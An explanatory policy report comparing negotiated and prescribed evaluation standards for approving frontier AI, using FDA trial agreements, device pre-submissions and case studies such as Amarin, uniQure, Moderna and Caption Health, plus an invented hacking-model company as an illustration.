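# Negotiated and prescribed evaluation standards for approving high-stakes AI

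## What is the difference between a negotiated and a prescribed standard?

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator accepts evidence about it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and the riskiest medical devices this way, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for new aircraft designs. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and the heads of several AI companies have proposed something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Every such regime needs a standard for what kind of evidence is required and how much is enough. With a negotiated standard, the regulator and one developer agree on the requirements for one product, whereas with a prescribed standard, a regulator or technical committee sets them in advance for every product of a kind.

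The choice between a negotiated and a prescribed standard matters more under approval regulation than under other kinds, because a company that fails earns nothing from the product. The AI Now Institute's policy study *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator's power and a company's incentive to comply are both strongest just before a product enters the market. Large technology firms can treat later fines as a routine business expense, and the FDA has a much weaker record of acting against drugs already on sale.

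### What a standard consists of

Companies tested their products long before the law required it, but not always for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its control laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient, and killed more than 100 people, according to the history in *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of AI. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962 it also required clinical trials of effectiveness.

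The evidence requirement, meaning what a developer must show and with what kind of support, changed in those years. A requirement as broad as "show that the drug is safe" leaves open how to test the drug. A test protocol is a written procedure that specifies what the testers test, how they do it and how they score the results. For a drug trial, it covers who may enrol, what dose they take, which outcome counts and how the statisticians will analyse the data. An acceptance criterion is the result a product must reach to pass. People can agree on a protocol and still disagree about the criterion, because the same hacking test can be lenient or strict depending on the pass mark.

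When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, he asked for a licensing agency, a set of tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment, and independent experts to confirm that it had met the stated thresholds. His short proposal left open who would choose the tests and whether a regulator could adapt them to one company's model.

### Timing, authorship and binding force

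When to set a standard, who writes it and how strictly to enforce it are separate choices, and real regimes mix them. The word "negotiated" tends to suggest a standard that comes late, is written mostly by the developer and is weakly enforced, while "prescribed" suggests the opposite.

Timing concerns whether anyone has seen the product when the standard is set. A standard can also be set after the product exists but before the evidence used to judge it does. In a US Special Protocol Assessment (SPA), for example, a drug developer asks the FDA to agree to the critical design elements of a trial before it starts. The drug already exists, and the two sides have usually met to discuss earlier results, but the trial has not yet produced any. Agreeing at this point makes it hard for either side to choose a convenient criterion after seeing the trial's results.

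The regulator, the developer or a standards body (a committee that publishes technical requirements for an industry) can write the standard, and they often share the work. *Certified Safe* proposes using the FAA's method for AI. The regulator would list the requirements for one model in a document called a certification basis, and the developer would plan a set of experiments to meet each requirement. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the British Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a similar split at the FDA, where developers carry the burden of proof but test under a protocol agreed with the agency.

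An agreement can bind one side much more than the other. Under the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* guidance (2018), once a trial begins, the agency may change an agreement only with the developer's written consent or if a senior official identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. The developer can run the trial without any agreement, and if it makes one and then departs from the protocol, it mainly loses the FDA's commitment. The guidance's introduction also states that even a trial run exactly as agreed may not support a successful application.

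The table below includes several other procedures. A pre-submission is a device developer's formal request for FDA feedback on its planned evidence before it files an application. A special condition is an extra FAA requirement for a novel feature that the general rules do not cover. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own document describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

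| Regime | When does the standard take shape? | Who writes it? | How firmly does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trial agreement | After the drug exists, before the trial starts | The developer proposes; the FDA agrees or declines | Firmly on the FDA for the critical design elements; approval stays open |
| US device pre-submission | During development, before the application | The developer proposes; the FDA comments | Lightly: the feedback is advice |
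| US aircraft certification | General rules beforehand; special conditions once the FAA has seen the design | The FAA sets requirements; the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance | Firmly on the manufacturer, which must satisfy every item |
| Chinese generative AI testing | Beforehand, for all services open to the public | A national standards committee | Firmly on the developer in practice; officials keep some discretion |
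| Frontier safety framework | Before a given model, with revisions when the developer chooses | The developer | Loosely, except where a law obliges the developer to follow its own framework |
| US frontier model review | Partly beforehand, through a classified benchmark; the rest is unclear | Federal agencies, with developers helping to design the framework | Voluntary on paper; disputed in practice |

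Frontier safety frameworks don't fit this distinction well. Within a company, a framework works like a prescribed standard because it exists before the next model and applies to all the company's models. But no regulator has agreed to the framework or has to accept the evidence before a model is released, so a framework alone is not approval regulation.

The US review is even harder to classify. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", powerful enough for review before release. The NSA decides using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. That part resembles a prescribed standard that developers cannot read. They cannot opt out of it either, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed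 out, and the agency may or may not tell them the result. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the government runs a licensing system anyway, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its point about binding force is fair, since a developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline.

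### What lawyers mean by rules and standards

Legal scholars draw a related distinction between rules and standards, and the similar vocabulary can be confusing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal commands by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 50. The content of a standard is decided only when someone applies it to past conduct, as when a court decides whether a driver went too fast for the conditions. Kaplow mainly compares the costs of writing, following and applying each.

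Kaplow also separates when a requirement is fixed from how detailed it is, a point he repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). Both rules and standards can be crude or very detailed. This distinction helps explain why a fixed AI test might let a dangerous model through. Its designers may have fixed it too early, or the test may have been too simple. In the second case, a more elaborate test, still fixed in advance, could do better.

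A negotiated evidence plan falls between Kaplow's two types. The parties settle its content after they know the product but before they have the evidence. The model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* comes closer to this situation. Companies take some first steps, and the regulator learns from them what compliance would cost before it sets the requirement. Companies that guessed the requirement wrong then pay to adjust.

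"Standard" here means any settled account of what evidence is enough, regardless of who settled it or when. This is broader than Kaplow's use of the word, and he would call a prescribed standard a rule.

### One model, two routes

Suppose a company called Halyard has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Halyard wants to sell access to the public, with safeguards that make the model refuse criminal requests. The company, its regulator and all the figures are invented.

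Under the prescribed route, the regulator published its test protocol eighteen months ago. An examiner gives the model 200 hacking tasks, with the safeguards on and an hour for each, and the model passes if it completes no more than 10. Halyard knows all this while it is still training the model, and can change anything about the model to fit the protocol. The regulator knows nothing about the model, and can revise the protocol only for all developers at once and after a public consultation.

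Before Halyard applies, its engineers discover that several copies of the model working together for days get much further than one copy working for an hour. The protocol doesn't cover this, and Halyard doesn't mention it. The model completes 8 tasks. The examiner may have doubts but has no grounds to refuse the application, and the regulator approves it. A month later, a rival's model completes 11 tasks and fails, even though the rival watches its customers far more closely than Halyard does and would probably catch a criminal sooner.

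On the negotiated route, Halyard first sends the regulator a briefing about the model and a proposed evidence plan. Halyard still knows much more than the regulator and decides what goes into the briefing. But the regulator's staff can ask questions, and they ask whether copies of the model can work as a team. Halyard has to answer honestly, because a false or incomplete answer would be a reason to cancel any agreement, as it can be under the FDA's procedure.

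The staff now want a three-day test in which a team of copies attacks a well-defended network. Halyard objects to the cost and the delay. It offers a one-day test instead, followed by two months of release to 50 vetted customers, during which outside testers will stage 20 attempts at misuse. At this stage either side can change any part of the plan or walk away. They settle on Halyard's version and agree on two acceptance criteria. The copies must not take over the network, and Halyard's monitoring must catch at least 18 of the 20 attempts.

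From then on, neither side can change the plan alone unless a serious new scientific problem turns up. The network survives its day, and the monitoring catches 19 attempts. The regulator reads the whole file and approves it, though it was always free to reject it.

On the negotiated route, the regulator learned the most important fact about the model but then let Halyard shorten the test that would have explored it. Nobody will find out what the copies would have done on the third day. Another developer might have insisted on half a day or accepted all three, and unless the regulator publishes the plans, outsiders will not know that the tests differed. On the prescribed route, anyone can read the protocol and check that 8 is below the limit of 10, but that result is little help in judging the danger that Halyard's engineers had found.

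### Four criteria for comparing them

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute sees the risk as greatest in new fields, where clear benchmarks do not yet exist and companies employ most of the experts. The AI Now Institute also points to staff moving between the FDA and industry, and to the fees that companies pay towards the agency's reviews. Negotiation gives a developer an obvious opportunity to press its case, as Halyard did. A committee that writes a prescribed standard can also depend on industry experts, and any concessions it makes apply to every developer.

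Flexibility is how easily a standard can be updated to cover a new capability or scientific finding. Halyard's regulator could ask about teams of copies in an afternoon under the negotiated standard, but needed a public consultation under the prescribed one. Flexibility also lets a regulator relax a requirement quickly.

Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can see the standard, the evidence and the reasons for a decision. A prescribed standard is easy to publish, but a government can still keep it secret, as the NSA's benchmark shows. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration had declined to hand over key documents about its framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy can also make the other problems worse. According to *A secret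 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, so a smaller competitor must prepare for a review whose terms its rivals already know.

Consistency means that similar products get similar treatment. Axios, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, described the US approach in June 2026 as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which left companies unsure what to expect. A fixed protocol is more consistent almost by design, but it can also be consistently wrong. Halyard's more careful rival, shut out of the market by a single task, would have reason to complain about the test even though it treated both companies alike.

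## How do drug developers and regulators agree a trial design, and does the agreement hold?

Drug regulators have negotiated evidence requirements with individual companies for decades, so medicine is a good place to check whether such agreements last. New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, and phase 2 trials look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials supply most of the evidence for approval, and they can enrol thousands of patients and run for years. If the regulator rejects the design of a phase 3 trial after it has finished, the company has lost much of the time and money it spent.

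Congress created the Special Protocol Assessment in 1997 to reduce this risk. Valentine and Varond (2016), in *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*, explain that companies had complained that new staff or new thinking in an FDA review division led to new demands long after a trial had begun. Many agreements are less formal: company and agency staff meet, and the agency records its views in minutes or written comments, much as it does for device makers that use pre-submissions. Two recent disputes, over a gene therapy and a flu vaccine, concerned agreements of this kind.

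### The Special Protocol Assessment, step by step

Under the FDA's 2018 guidance, a developer should discuss a planned trial with the agency before seeking agreement on its design, usually at the meeting held at the end of phase 2. The two sides use this meeting to identify the difficult parts of the design. They can also discuss whether a single trial could be enough for approval, because the later agreement will not settle that.

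The developer then sends a request covering one trial, with the complete protocol, a statistical plan and specific questions for the FDA to answer. The developer has to justify the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes the trial measures) and the control group (the patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison). It also has to explain how it will limit bias and deal with missing data. A trial that has begun screening patients no longer qualifies. Valentine and Varond note that a 2016 draft of the guidance recommended applying at least 90 days before the trial starts, and they advise applying much earlier because the negotiations can be long.

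The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. Its reviewers concentrate on the parts of the protocol that could decide whether the trial can support approval, such as the entry criteria, dose, endpoints and planned analyses, rather than checking every line. The developer can correct small problems during the 45 days. If it sends a lengthy new argument or revisions the FDA didn't ask for, the agency ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn, and a revised protocol restarts the 45 days. Reviewers can also consult outside experts or an advisory committee, which may delay the answer. The public generally cannot attend those committee discussions.

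At the end of its review, the FDA sends a letter listing what it agrees and disagrees with. If a critical disagreement remains, the developer receives a "No Agreement" letter, though this may still record agreement on some points. The developer can then revise the protocol and resubmit it, usually for another 45-day review, or ask for a meeting about the disputed points. Running the trial without an agreement does not rule out approval, because the FDA will judge the eventual application on its data either way.

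### What the FDA commits itself to

The FDA can abandon an agreement during a trial without the developer's consent only over a substantial scientific issue. Examples in the guidance include new data that cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients, changes in how doctors diagnose or manage the disease, a new safety problem with the drug or its class, and false or missing information in the developer's request.

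Before cancelling an agreement, the division director writes to the developer with reasons and offers a meeting, where the developer can present further data. If the director still decides to cancel, the developer is entitled to another meeting and can then appeal to more senior officials.

A drug can still fail to win approval when the agreement holds. The trial may fail, it may show side effects that outweigh the benefit, or the rest of the application may be too weak. The agency can also decline to open a review.

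Valentine and Varond objected that the draft's examples of a scientific issue left the FDA with almost unlimited discretion. The final version did little to meet their objection, since it kept the three examples they had criticised and added the one about false or missing information. In practice, the FDA's drug centre rescinded less than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it issued between 1997 and 2016. The agency attributes this low rate to its careful review of requests.

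That rate probably understates the risk to a successful developer. Many phase 3 trials fail or stop early, and the FDA then has little reason to revisit the agreement. A company with a positive trial would instead want to know how often the FDA has cancelled agreements for positive trials, as it did in the best-known cancellation.

### Amarin and the triglyceride trial

Amarin sells Vascepa, a purified omega-3 drug made from fish oil. The FDA has approved it for people with severely raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, above 500 milligrams per decilitre. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group with levels between 200 and 500. In 2009 it reached a Special Protocol Assessment agreement with the FDA for a single phase 3 trial, ANCHOR, with a fall in triglycerides as the main endpoint.

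Triglycerides were a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure used in place of outcomes patients care about, in this case heart attacks and strokes. Using a surrogate makes a trial much shorter. ANCHOR lasted 12 weeks and treated 702 patients who were already on statins. *Efficacy and Safety of Eicosapentaenoic Acid Ethyl Ester (AMR101) Therapy* (Ballantyne and colleagues, 2012) reported that the higher dose lowered triglycerides by 21.5% compared with placebo. The trial also met its secondary endpoints, and Amarin applied for the wider use.

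By then, large trials had cast doubt on the surrogate. They found that fenofibrate and niacin, two other drugs that lower triglycerides, did not significantly reduce heart attacks and strokes when patients took them with a statin. Some of those results came out after the 2009 agreement. In October 2013 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether lower triglycerides were enough to justify approval for the wider group, and the committee voted 9 to 2 against. The FDA then rescinded the agreement and told Amarin that it needed to show that the drug reduced cardiovascular events.

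Amarin appealed within the FDA, and the agency's Office of New Drugs denied the appeal in September 2014. The following year the company won a court ruling that allowed it to tell doctors truthfully about ANCHOR's results, but the wider approval had to wait for a different trial.

Amarin already had that trial under way. REDUCE-IT followed 8,179 patients on statins who had raised triglycerides and either cardiovascular disease or diabetes with other risk factors. The trial had its own agreement with the FDA, and that agreement held. *Cardiovascular Risk Reduction with Icosapent Ethyl for Hypertriglyceridemia* (Bhatt et al., 2019) reported that over a median of 4.9 years, 17.2% of patients taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in a high-risk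 group.

The FDA had good grounds in 2013 to distrust triglycerides as a surrogate, even though Vascepa went on to prevent heart attacks and strokes in REDUCE-IT. Later evidence suggests that lower triglycerides were not the reason for that benefit. Das Pradhan and colleagues (2022), in *Triglyceride Lowering with Pemafibrate to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk*, tested another drug in people with diabetes and triglycerides in ANCHOR's range. It lowered triglycerides by about a quarter but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Some researchers also argue that the mineral oil in REDUCE-IT's placebo harmed the control group and exaggerated Vascepa's benefit. Still, Vascepa probably works, and the FDA's decision delayed its wider approval by about six years.

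The FDA's timing is harder to defend, because it raised its doubts in public only after Amarin had finished the trial and applied. Under the 2018 guidance, staff should convey a decision to cancel an agreement as early as possible. ANCHOR's agreement lasted four years before the FDA cancelled it. Tests of frontier AI models can go out of date within months, so an AI regulator with the same escape clause would probably have to consider cancelling agreements more often.

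### uniQure and the external control group

The biotechnology company uniQure is developing AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Surgeons deliver it once, directly into the brain. uniQure (2026) reports that 16 patients in the US study received the therapy and 10 had a sham procedure, but four of those 10 later received the therapy too. A European study of 13 patients had no control group.

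To judge the effect over three years, uniQure compared the treated patients with an external control group, which it built by statistically matching them to people outside the trial. Those people came from Enroll-HD, a database that tracks the natural course of the disease. Matching can only account for characteristics that the database records. People who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may differ from other patients in ways the database does not record, and they may also do better on some tests because they know they were treated.

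uniQure believed that the FDA had accepted this approach. Giboney, in *FDA backtracks on Huntington’s disease gene therapy*, quotes the company's statement that the agency advised in November 2024 that the comparison "may serve as the primary basis" for an application. The two sides met again in the second quarter of 2025. According to TipRanks' *uniQure provides regulatory update on AMT-130 for Huntington's disease*, the FDA stood by its earlier agreement on a composite rating scale for the disease, and the company reported alignment on key parts of the statistical plan.

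In September 2025, uniQure announced three-year results that favoured the treated patients. After a meeting with the FDA on 29 October, uniQure (2025) told investors it believed the agency no longer agreed that the comparison might be adequate as primary evidence. The official minutes confirmed this, according to HDBuzz's *UniQure Receives FDA Meeting Minutes on AMT-130 While Community Support Remains Strong*. After another meeting, uniQure (2026) told patients in March that the FDA could not agree that the data were sufficient.

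The FDA reversed itself again in June 2026. Boggs reported in *Flexibility restored?* that the agency would accept the three-year data in an application for accelerated approval. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and then requires a trial to confirm the benefit. Bell (2026) linked the change to the departures of FDA commissioner Marty Makary and biologics head Vinay Prasad in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*.

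uniQure applied in September, and the FDA accepted the application for review on 2 November, with a decision due by 1 May 2027. secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026) summarises the company's filing. The FDA tentatively plans to consult an advisory committee, and the confirmatory trial will randomly assign about 200 patients, two-thirds of them to the therapy, and compare their ability to function after three years. In the meantime the evidence may have weakened. Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) reports that the four-year results, released in September, missed statistical significance.

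Most public information about these meetings comes from uniQure, which has an interest in presenting the 2024 advice as firm. Yet even by the company's account, the FDA said only that the data "may" serve. The agency had agreed how to measure and analyse the effect but had not promised that the result would be enough. The October reversal could therefore have been a legitimate judgement about thin evidence. The June reversal is more troubling because the agency went back to accepting the same three-year data after its leaders had changed.

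Congress designed the Special Protocol Assessment to protect companies from such changes, but uniQure could not have used it for these studies in 2024 because they were already running.

### Moderna and the comparison vaccine

Moderna's dispute is better documented, because both sides' statements are public. In April 2024 the company sent the FDA its protocol for a phase 3 trial of mRNA-1010, a seasonal flu vaccine, in people aged 50 and over. The control group would receive a standard-dose flu vaccine. US health authorities prefer high-dose vaccines or two other enhanced types for people aged 65 and over, so a standard dose is easier to outperform in that age group.

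Moderna (2026) published the FDA's written reply, in which the agency agreed that "it would be acceptable to use a licensed standard dose influenza vaccine" but recommended one of the preferred vaccines for older participants. The FDA also agreed with Moderna's plan to include statements about this in the consent form if it used the standard dose for them. Moderna went ahead with the standard dose in September 2024. In August 2025, after the trial had succeeded, the FDA met with Moderna, asked for extra analyses and warned that the comparator would be a "significant issue" in its review.

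On 3 February 2026 the FDA refused to review the application. Prasad, who signed the letter, gave the choice of control group as the only reason. He wrote that the control group did not reflect the best available standard of care, so the trial was not "adequate and well-controlled", the legal test for evidence of effectiveness. He also maintained that this was consistent with the FDA's earlier advice. A commentator for NEJM (2026) mocked that claim by pointing to the word "acceptable".

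Moderna replied that neither the regulation nor the FDA's flu vaccine guidance mentions a best available standard of care. It added that the FDA had approved two of the preferred vaccines for older people based on similar trials. Prasad's argument has some merit, because the FDA had recommended a stronger comparator in writing and Moderna chose not to use one in its main trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-Based Vaccine BLA* cites an FDA finding that in 26% of refusal letters the applicant had ignored explicit advice. But a recommendation that a company may decline is a weak basis for refusing to review its application.

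The refusal lasted about two weeks. Moderna proposed seeking ordinary approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over, with a further trial in the older group. CIDRAP's *Double-reverse* reported that the FDA accepted the application on those terms.

In a June briefing document for its advisory committee, the FDA's reviewers found no major deficiencies in the efficacy data, but they still thought that a trial in older people should use one of the preferred vaccines as its comparator (FDA, 2026). The main trial had enrolled 40,805 people, and 411 of those given Moderna's vaccine caught flu, compared with 557 of those given the standard-dose vaccine. The risk of flu was about 27% lower with Moderna's vaccine, both overall and among people aged 65 and over.

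For the older group, the reviewers relied mainly on a second trial, in which 3,003 people received either Moderna's vaccine or a high-dose flu vaccine, the right comparator. The trial measured antibodies as a surrogate for illness, and Moderna's vaccine produced a stronger response to all four flu strains tested. The FDA gave this trial more weight than the first, which measured illness but used the wrong comparator.

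The committee backed the vaccine unanimously, and the FDA approved it on 5 August 2026. The FDA's approval letter, *Accelerated BLA Approval* (2026), requires Moderna to compare the vaccine with a high-dose one in people aged 65 and over, and to submit a final report by May 2030. If the study fails to confirm the benefit, the FDA may withdraw approval for that group. The FDA had recommended this comparison in 2024, but it became compulsory only after the vaccine had reached the market.

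Moderna lost little time, but CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* argues that the damage to the FDA's credibility will last longer. The FDA had called the control group acceptable while recommending a different one, so each side could rely on the part of that advice it preferred. A Special Protocol Assessment might have avoided the dispute, because the developer must justify its choice of control group and the FDA must state in its letter what it does and does not agree with.

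### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers "scientific advice", a procedure closer to the FDA's ordinary meetings than to its Special Protocol Assessment. A developer can ask for advice at any stage of development, sending its questions with its own proposed answers. A specialist working party drafts a reply, and the agency's main committee for human medicines adopts it, usually within 40 or 70 days. The advice binds neither side, but a developer that departs from it should explain why when it applies for approval.

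Two studies have examined whether developers that follow regulators' advice do better. Regnstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications*, looked at 188 applications that the EMA's committee decided, or that companies withdrew, between 2004 and 2007, of which 137 succeeded. In 59 cases, the developer had received advice on the main endpoint, the control group or the statistical methods of its most important trials, and the researchers judged afterwards whether the developer had followed it. About 97% of the 39 applications from developers that had followed the advice won approval, compared with 30% of the 20 from developers that had not.

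Hofer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, studied applications from 2008 to 2012 and found a smaller gap. The success rate was 85% for developers that had followed the advice and 41% for those that had not.

Neither gap is a good estimate of what the advice achieves, because companies chose whether to comply. A company with a promising drug and plenty of money can run the larger trial or use the tougher comparator that the EMA recommends. One with a weaker drug may avoid that comparator because it expects to lose, and a small company may not be able to pay for the trial. These companies' applications would have fared differently even without the advice. Regnstrom and colleagues found that larger companies succeeded more often, which fits this explanation.

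In their figures, developers that received advice, whether or not they followed it, succeeded about 75% of the time, barely more than the 72% for those that received none. If advice greatly improved a typical application, the difference should be larger, unless companies mostly seek advice on their hardest cases, which is also plausible.

Approval is also an imperfect measure of success here, because the committee that adopts the advice also judges the application. A high approval rate among developers who follow the advice might mean that their trials were better, or only that the committee tends to accept designs it has already endorsed. Either way, the advice gives companies a fairly reliable guide to what the regulator will accept. However, approval rates don't measure whether drugs approved this way are safer or more effective, which is what patients need to know.

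Hofer and colleagues also found that the EMA considered about two-thirds of the plans it reviewed unsuitable for later judging a drug's benefits and risks, and that developers changed 63% of those plans after receiving its advice. This is more direct evidence that negotiation alters trials while they can still be fixed, though it can't show how many of the changes led to better decisions.

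## How is the evidence for AI medical devices settled before submission?

Makers of medical devices, including AI software, settle evidence with the FDA before they apply through a looser process than drug companies use. Instead of a Special Protocol Assessment, most use the pre-submission, a formal request for feedback. The FDA receives thousands of pre-submissions a year. A negotiated standard sometimes becomes a prescribed one, because the FDA can later turn what it accepted from one company into a written rule for that company's competitors.

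### What a company can usefully ask

The FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) explains the Q-Submission programme, which covers pre-submissions and several other kinds of formal exchange with the agency. In a pre-submission, a company describes its device, the intended use, its earlier dealings with the agency and the type of application it plans to file, then asks specific questions. The FDA advises asking no more than ten questions on no more than four substantial topics, because its answer to one question often affects another. A statistical plan counts as one topic, and so does a plan for future changes to an AI model. The agency estimates that an average request takes 137 hours to prepare.

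The most useful questions ask for the FDA's view on a proposal. A company might ask whether its endpoints suit the proposed use, or whether its security analysis covers the right kinds of attack. The guidance discourages open questions such as "What should my clinical study design be?" FDA staff don't have time to design studies, and they won't review finished data in advance or predict whether an application will succeed. Advice helps most before testing begins, but a company that still expects to change its technology may be asking too early.

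Under this arrangement, the developer writes the first draft of its own standard, and reviewers respond to that draft and concentrate on the questions the developer asks. The guidance warns that the FDA may later want data on topics it didn't mention. Halyard, the invented company with the hacking model, could have left out any question about teams of copies. A real device maker takes a risk by doing that, because reviewers will see the whole application and can raise the matter then, after the company has paid for its tests.

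### The timetable and the minutes

The FDA checks within 15 days that a request is complete. It aims to send written feedback by day 70, or five days before a meeting if that comes sooner. Companies that want a meeting usually get an hour between days 70 and 75. Reviewers are unlikely to respond to new material brought to the meeting, since they will have had no time to study it.

The company drafts the minutes and submits them within 15 days. If the FDA wants changes, it aims to return an edited version within 30 days, which becomes final 15 days later unless the company objects. If it does, the two sides discuss the objection by phone, and the final minutes record any remaining disagreement. Nobody may record the meeting itself. The written record can matter later, as uniQure's dispute with the FDA was largely about what the agency had said in meetings. A device maker at least has written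 answers before the meeting starts. Outsiders generally don't see any of this, because the FDA keeps even the existence of a request confidential, subject to freedom of information law.

The number of requests has grown steadily. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that the agency's device centre received 3,843 pre-submissions in fiscal 2023 and 4,431 in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Another 3,421 arrived in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. For the 2025 requests, the centre took an average of 62 days to send feedback and met its deadline about 97% of the time, although the slowest reply took 307 days. Slightly more than half of the companies that received feedback then had a meeting.

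Two months is quick for medical devices but long for a developer that retrains its model every few weeks. A draft of the next agreement on industry fees, which MedTech Dive described in 2026, would have the FDA answer some follow-up requests within 45 days, starting by the end of 2027.

### How far the advice commits the FDA

The FDA says it intends not to change its feedback if the later application matches what the company described. It makes exceptions for important new safety or effectiveness issues, which can arise from new science, changes in medical care or new information about the device. When it changes its feedback, it should acknowledge the change, document the reasons and get approval from the appropriate managers. A company that has not started its study within a year of receiving feedback should check that the feedback still applies.

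The company may ignore the feedback, but should explain why in its application. Following the feedback does not guarantee approval, since reviewers may raise further questions once they have all the evidence.

This is formally a weaker commitment than a Special Protocol Assessment, but the difference may be smaller in practice because the FDA can change device advice on much the same grounds as it can cancel one of those agreements. The advice itself is often vaguer than the commitment to follow it. Many of the model questions in the guidance ask whether a plan is "acceptable", "adequate" or "appropriate". The FDA had used the word "acceptable" in writing to Moderna and still refused, at first, to review its vaccine. A careful device maker would ask what the agency would prefer as well as what it would accept.

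### Agreeing on future changes

AI developers often want to retrain their software after it reaches the market, but each new version could need another application, because significant changes to a device ordinarily require one. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer and the agency agree beforehand which changes the developer may make and how it will test them. The developer can then make any change that fits the plan without applying again.

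Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the developer writes a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA strongly recommends a pre-submission while the developer is drafting the plan. Once the FDA has authorised it, the plan works like a small prescribed standard for future versions of a single product.

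One such plan covers Caption Health's heart software, which uses ultrasound clips to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A doctor can edit the estimate and decides whether to use it. The FDA had already cleared the software when Caption applied in September 2022 to add the change plan, and the agency granted the request five months later. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four permitted kinds of change: training on more data, accepting additional views of the heart, improving how the software implements its core algorithms, and making those algorithms faster.

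Each new version has to meet several acceptance criteria. When the software picks out clips, it must reach 80% sensitivity (the share of suitable clips that it finds) and 80% positive predictive value (the share of its picks that really are suitable). For the estimate itself, Caption compares the software with expert cardiologists using the root mean square deviation:

$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-e_i)^2}$$

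Here $s_i$ is the software's estimate for patient $i$, $e_i$ is the expert's, and $n$ is the number of patients. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes extra weight. If the software were wrong by 3, 4 and 12 percentage points on three patients, the RMSD would be about 7.5. The limit is 9.2 when the software uses its best available view or combines several views, and 11.024 for a new view on its own. A version can therefore pass even if it is badly wrong about an occasional patient.

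Caption had used the same two limits in the study behind its original clearance. That study covered 186 patients from three US hospitals, and the software achieved an RMSD of 7.21 on the best available view, well below the limit of 9.2. Going by the published criteria alone, Caption could release an update less accurate than the version it replaces. The public summary gives only the key criteria, so the full plan may rule this out.

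A developer that keeps testing new versions on the same scans will eventually find one that does well on them by luck. To guard against this, the plan also requires Caption to include a minimum share of new data in its test sets and limits how many times it can use a test set for the same purpose. The summary omits both figures, so outsiders can't judge how strict these limits are.

Even a well-designed plan depends on the data behind it. Nearly half of the 186 scans came from one model of ultrasound machine, and another model supplied only two. The FDA's summary reports no statistically significant differences in accuracy between machines, but two scans are too few to reliably detect a difference for that model.

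### From one device to a rule

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need, with class III the strictest. Any new type of device starts in class III, however low its risk, and needs full premarket approval. A developer that thinks this is excessive can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA may then place the device in class II and write "special controls", requirements that apply to every device of that type. Later developers can use the easier 510(k) route, where they must show that their device meets these controls and is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

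Caption needed a De Novo review because the change plan made its software a new type of device. The FDA granted the request in February 2023 but did not add the controls to the federal code until June 2026, in the final order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The order is quite different from Caption's own plan.

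| | What Caption and the FDA agreed | What the rule requires of later devices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | RMSD below 9.2, or 11.024 for a single new view | Objective measures showing that the algorithms "function as intended"; no pass mark |
| Test data | A minimum share of new data and limited reuse | Data independent of the training set, with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts" |
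| Future changes | Four permitted kinds | A documented plan and test methods for whatever changes the developer intends |
| Information for users | Notices about updates and a revised manual | A statement that a plan exists, a version history and an account of how users will learn of changes |

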